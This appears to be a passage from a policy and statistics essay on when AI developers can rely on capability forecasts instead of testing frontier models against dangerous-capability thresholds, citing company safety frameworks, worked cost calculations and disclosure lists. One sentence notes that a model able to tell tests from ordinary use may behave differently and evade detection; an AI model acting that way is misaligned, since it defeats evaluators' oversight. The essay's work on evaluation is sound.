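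Forecasts still matter in two places. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress and automation plausibly explains much of it. The company also promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Applying this second commitment requires a forecast about other developers' model families, about which Anthropic has the least information.

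Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses extrapolation to set alert thresholds. For each critical capability level, the company chooses a threshold that should flag when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or adjust the threshold if rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate.

A later version of an assessed model needs another full assessment only if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To decide this, Google DeepMind considers the model's provenance, size, modality and general benchmark scores, and it may add quick tests of the dangerous capability. Under the EU Code, a developer must run tests specific to the risk before it can claim that a model is similarly safe. Without such tests, Google DeepMind has to infer from the model's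 general capability that the dangerous capability hasn't changed much. That inference is plausible for a small update, but post-training on security tasks could make a model much better at hacking without changing its general benchmark scores.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a High capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches a Critical threshold. OpenAI uses quick tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and periodically validates those tests with deeper ones. It also treats High capability in AI self-improvement as an early warning, because by the time a model reaches that level, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work needed for the Critical level.

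In all three frameworks, the main evidence that a model has crossed a threshold comes from testing that model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds the same in most company policies.

### A forecast of 40 and a threshold of 50

Suppose a developer forecasts that a new model will score 40 on a test of a dangerous capability, and a score above 50 calls for new safeguards. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance that the model crosses the threshold is

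p = 1 − Φ((50 − 40)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Testing the model costs 1 unit, and missing a crossing costs 50. If the test always detects a crossing in time to avoid that cost, testing pays when 50p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 2%.

| Source of the error estimate | σ | Chance of crossing | Expected cost of skipping the test | Cheaper choice |
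|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models of families already in the fit | 4 | 0.6% | 0.3 | Skip |
| Families left out of the fit | 8 | 10.6% | 5.3 | Test |

The forecast is the same in both rows, so the choice of error estimate decides whether the developer runs the test. If the model belongs to a new family, the developer should use σ = 8. The developer doesn't need to know σ exactly, only whether it is above or below about 4.9, where the decision changes.

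Even 4 may not justify skipping the test. If the developer estimated both the average error and its spread from only five results, the chance of crossing is 4.2% under the t distribution that gave the interval for a sixth family. With the same spread, the developer would need 11 results to bring that chance below 2%.

The threshold of 50 is also uncertain, because it is an estimate of which score corresponds to danger. If the error in that estimate is independent of the forecast error and has a standard deviation of 6, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 for the smaller forecast error and √(8² + 6²) = 10 for the larger one. The chances of crossing the threshold rise to 8% and 16%, and testing is worthwhile in both cases.

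The case for testing is weaker if the test is unreliable. A test that detects only 60% of crossings is worth running only if p is above 3.3%. The cost of a missed crossing relative to the cost of the test matters even more. The two error estimates lead to different decisions only if this ratio is between about 9 and 160. For a capability that could contribute to mass casualties, the ratio is probably far higher, so the developer should test under either estimate.

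### How much evidence each use needs

| Use of the forecast | Cost if it is too high | Cost if it is too low | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a test earlier | An early test that finds nothing | The test happens on its usual date | Better accuracy than a simple baseline |
| Sizing a safety margin | Safeguards before they are necessary | A model crosses the threshold between tests | Errors on held-out families over a similar jump in scale |
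| Skipping a test | An unnecessary test | Nobody notices the crossing | Results from the target, held-out errors and random checks |
| Approving training or release | Delay | Harm without adequate safeguards | Secure training with tests along the way, and full tests before release |

Scheduling a test needs the least evidence, provided the usual test date stays in place as a backstop. If scores rise by 10 points a year, the central forecast puts the threshold crossing a year away, but an error of 8 points becomes an error of 0.8 years. The 95% range runs from about seven months ago to two and a half years from now. That range is too wide for planning a release, but it is a good reason to test soon.

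The developer can set its safety margin from the chance of a miss that it accepts. If it accepts a 2% chance, the forecast has to be at least 2.05σ below the danger threshold of 50. Any forecast above 41.8 should then trigger a closer look if σ = 4, and any forecast above 33.6 should if σ = 8. The forecast of 40 is therefore acceptable if σ is 4 but not if it is 8.

A developer that skips tests no longer learns whether its forecasts were right. To check them, it could test a random share of the models that qualify for skipping. If 10% of those models had crossed the threshold and the developer tested one in five, it would have a 65% chance of finding at least one crossing in its first ten tests, which would cover 50 qualifying models. OpenAI's deeper tests could serve this purpose if the company sometimes ran them on models that looked safe.

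Validation on other families can't support an approval when the acceptable chance of failure is very low. Suppose a missed crossing is 500 times as bad as a delay, so the developer should accept a failure rate of at most 0.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 1,500 independent families without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 59 families for a rate of 5%. The developer could get an estimate of 0.2% from much less data by fitting a normal curve, but only by assuming the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

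### Why sound links can make an unsound chain

Harm is several steps away from compute. A scaling relation may link compute to a benchmark score, another study may link the score to a dangerous capability, and a risk model may link the capability to harm. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence for each link separately does not establish the chain:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

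Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence to use inference C as declared, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference made by applying C₁ and then C₂.

One reason is that the end of one study in the chain may not match the start of the next. Reynolds describes each end by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differs, the missing step needs evidence.

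In Reynolds's invented example, one study finds that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it has the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a search-based legal tool. Neither result shows that the final memos are sound. If the tool leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both studies are correct. Reynolds also cites a real evaluation, which found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to legal research tools that their vendors had advertised as free of hallucination.

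The same gaps are easy to find between compute and harm:

| Link | Typical evidence | What may change before the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to benchmark score | A curve fitted on public base models | The deployed model has had post-training and can use tools |
| Benchmark score to dangerous capability | Expert tests of a few released models | Real attackers have more time and different targets |
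| Dangerous capability to harm | Past incidents and expert judgement | Safeguards, defences and the number of users change |

A chain can also fail when its links do meet. Let C be compute, B the benchmark result and Z whether a model has the dangerous capability. In the target population,

P(Z | C) = Σ_b P(Z | B = b, C) · P(B = b | C)

The scaling relation supplies the last factor. A study that links benchmark results to the capability usually estimates P(Z | B), without conditioning on C. That estimate can be used if compute gives no further information about the capability once B is known. A similar condition in the transport formula let source models of any size inform the forecast, but here the condition matters even for a prediction that makes no causal claim.

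For example, suppose half of all models with a high score on a cybersecurity benchmark are small models trained on a larger model's outputs, and the other half are large models. Of the small models, 10% can carry out a complete attack, compared with 50% of the large ones, so a study of all the high-scoring models reports 30%. Suppose also that a scaling relation correctly gives a planned large model an 80% chance of a high score, and that models with low scores can never carry out a complete attack. Multiplying the two results gives 0.8 × 30% = 24%, but the planned model is large, so the chance that it can carry out a complete attack is 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

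Comparing descriptions of the two studies would not reveal this error, because both cover the same models and benchmark. To find it, someone has to suspect that small and large models differ, and the published results have to list them separately. More generally, Reynolds argues that an average can erase a distinction that a later inference depends on.

The principle may seem obvious, and Reynolds accepts that existing theories of validity can accommodate it. Reynolds presents the contribution as a procedure for finding unsupported joins. The procedure doesn't estimate the size of the resulting error, and for causal claims Reynolds defers to the stricter requirements of transportability. The procedure is still useful here because different organisations often produce the studies behind each link, and none of them has to defend the whole chain.

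Testing the target model directly for the dangerous capability avoids the first two links in the chain. Reynolds calls this replacement rather than composition, because the new evidence doesn't confirm the earlier chain. A developer whose model passes such a test has learned about that model but hasn't shown that the scaling relation will work for the next one.

### Forecasting and measuring

Before training, a developer has nothing to measure, so any evidence about the planned model has to be a forecast. Waiting for measurements can also leave very little time to build safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company evaluated its upcoming model Astra over a few days in August 2026, concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards for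 Critical capabilities have to work during development, and a developer can't build strong security in a few days.

Measurement is also slow and expensive. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but developers often release new versions. A low measured score doesn't prove safety either, because tests can miss a capability if evaluators prompt the model poorly or give it too few tools, or if the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use and behaves differently.

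The argument for measuring every model is that transferred forecasts can fail, and only a test at the target scale can confirm one. Forecasts also give developers more room to make choices that suit them. A company that wants to skip a test can choose favourable source families or quote the within-family error, and an outsider may be unable to tell. Tests can be biased too, but someone else can repeat them on the same model.

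Forecasting and testing compete only when a forecast replaces a test. A developer can use a forecast to prepare security before training, then test checkpoints during training and use the results as anchor measurements. Suppose the original forecast was 40 with an error of 8, and a checkpoint test leads to a new forecast of 46 with an independent error of 4. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its squared error gives 44.8 with an error of 3.6. The combined forecast is much more precise, but the chance of crossing the threshold is still 7%, so the full test remains worthwhile.

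It is less clear whether a forecast alone should stop a training run. A developer that stopped at a 10.6% chance of crossing would be wrong about nine times in ten. Stronger security and more frequent checkpoints are usually a better response, as long as the developer can pause in time after a worrying checkpoint result. Stopping on a forecast is easier to defend if the capability could appear suddenly between checkpoints or the model could do serious harm before anyone had tested it.

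### What a forecast report should disclose

Under the Code, developers have to tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, which safety margins they used and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the argument. When that argument depends on a transferred forecast, an outsider needs more detail to check it. The report should disclose:

- the exact model version, test, prompts, tools, scoring method and period that the forecast covers;
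- the source families, any families left out and the reasons, and known links between families through developers, data or weights;
- which parameters come from other families and which from the target, with the size of every anchor model and its distance from the forecast;
- each mechanism that the forecaster assumes to be the same in the source and target families, and the evidence for it;
- the signed error for every held-out family, next to the error of a simple baseline, with the grouping of the families and the jump in scale;
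- the full range of the forecast, the number of independent families behind it and the method used to calculate it;
- the evidence that links the test score to the dangerous capability and the capability to harm, with separate results for different kinds of model;
- the decision that depends on the forecast, the assumed costs, and the probability at which the decision would change, all recorded before the forecaster saw the result;
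- all earlier forecasts made with the same method and how they turned out, including the misses;
- the date or event that ends the forecast's validity, such as a new round of post-training or a checkpoint score outside the predicted range.
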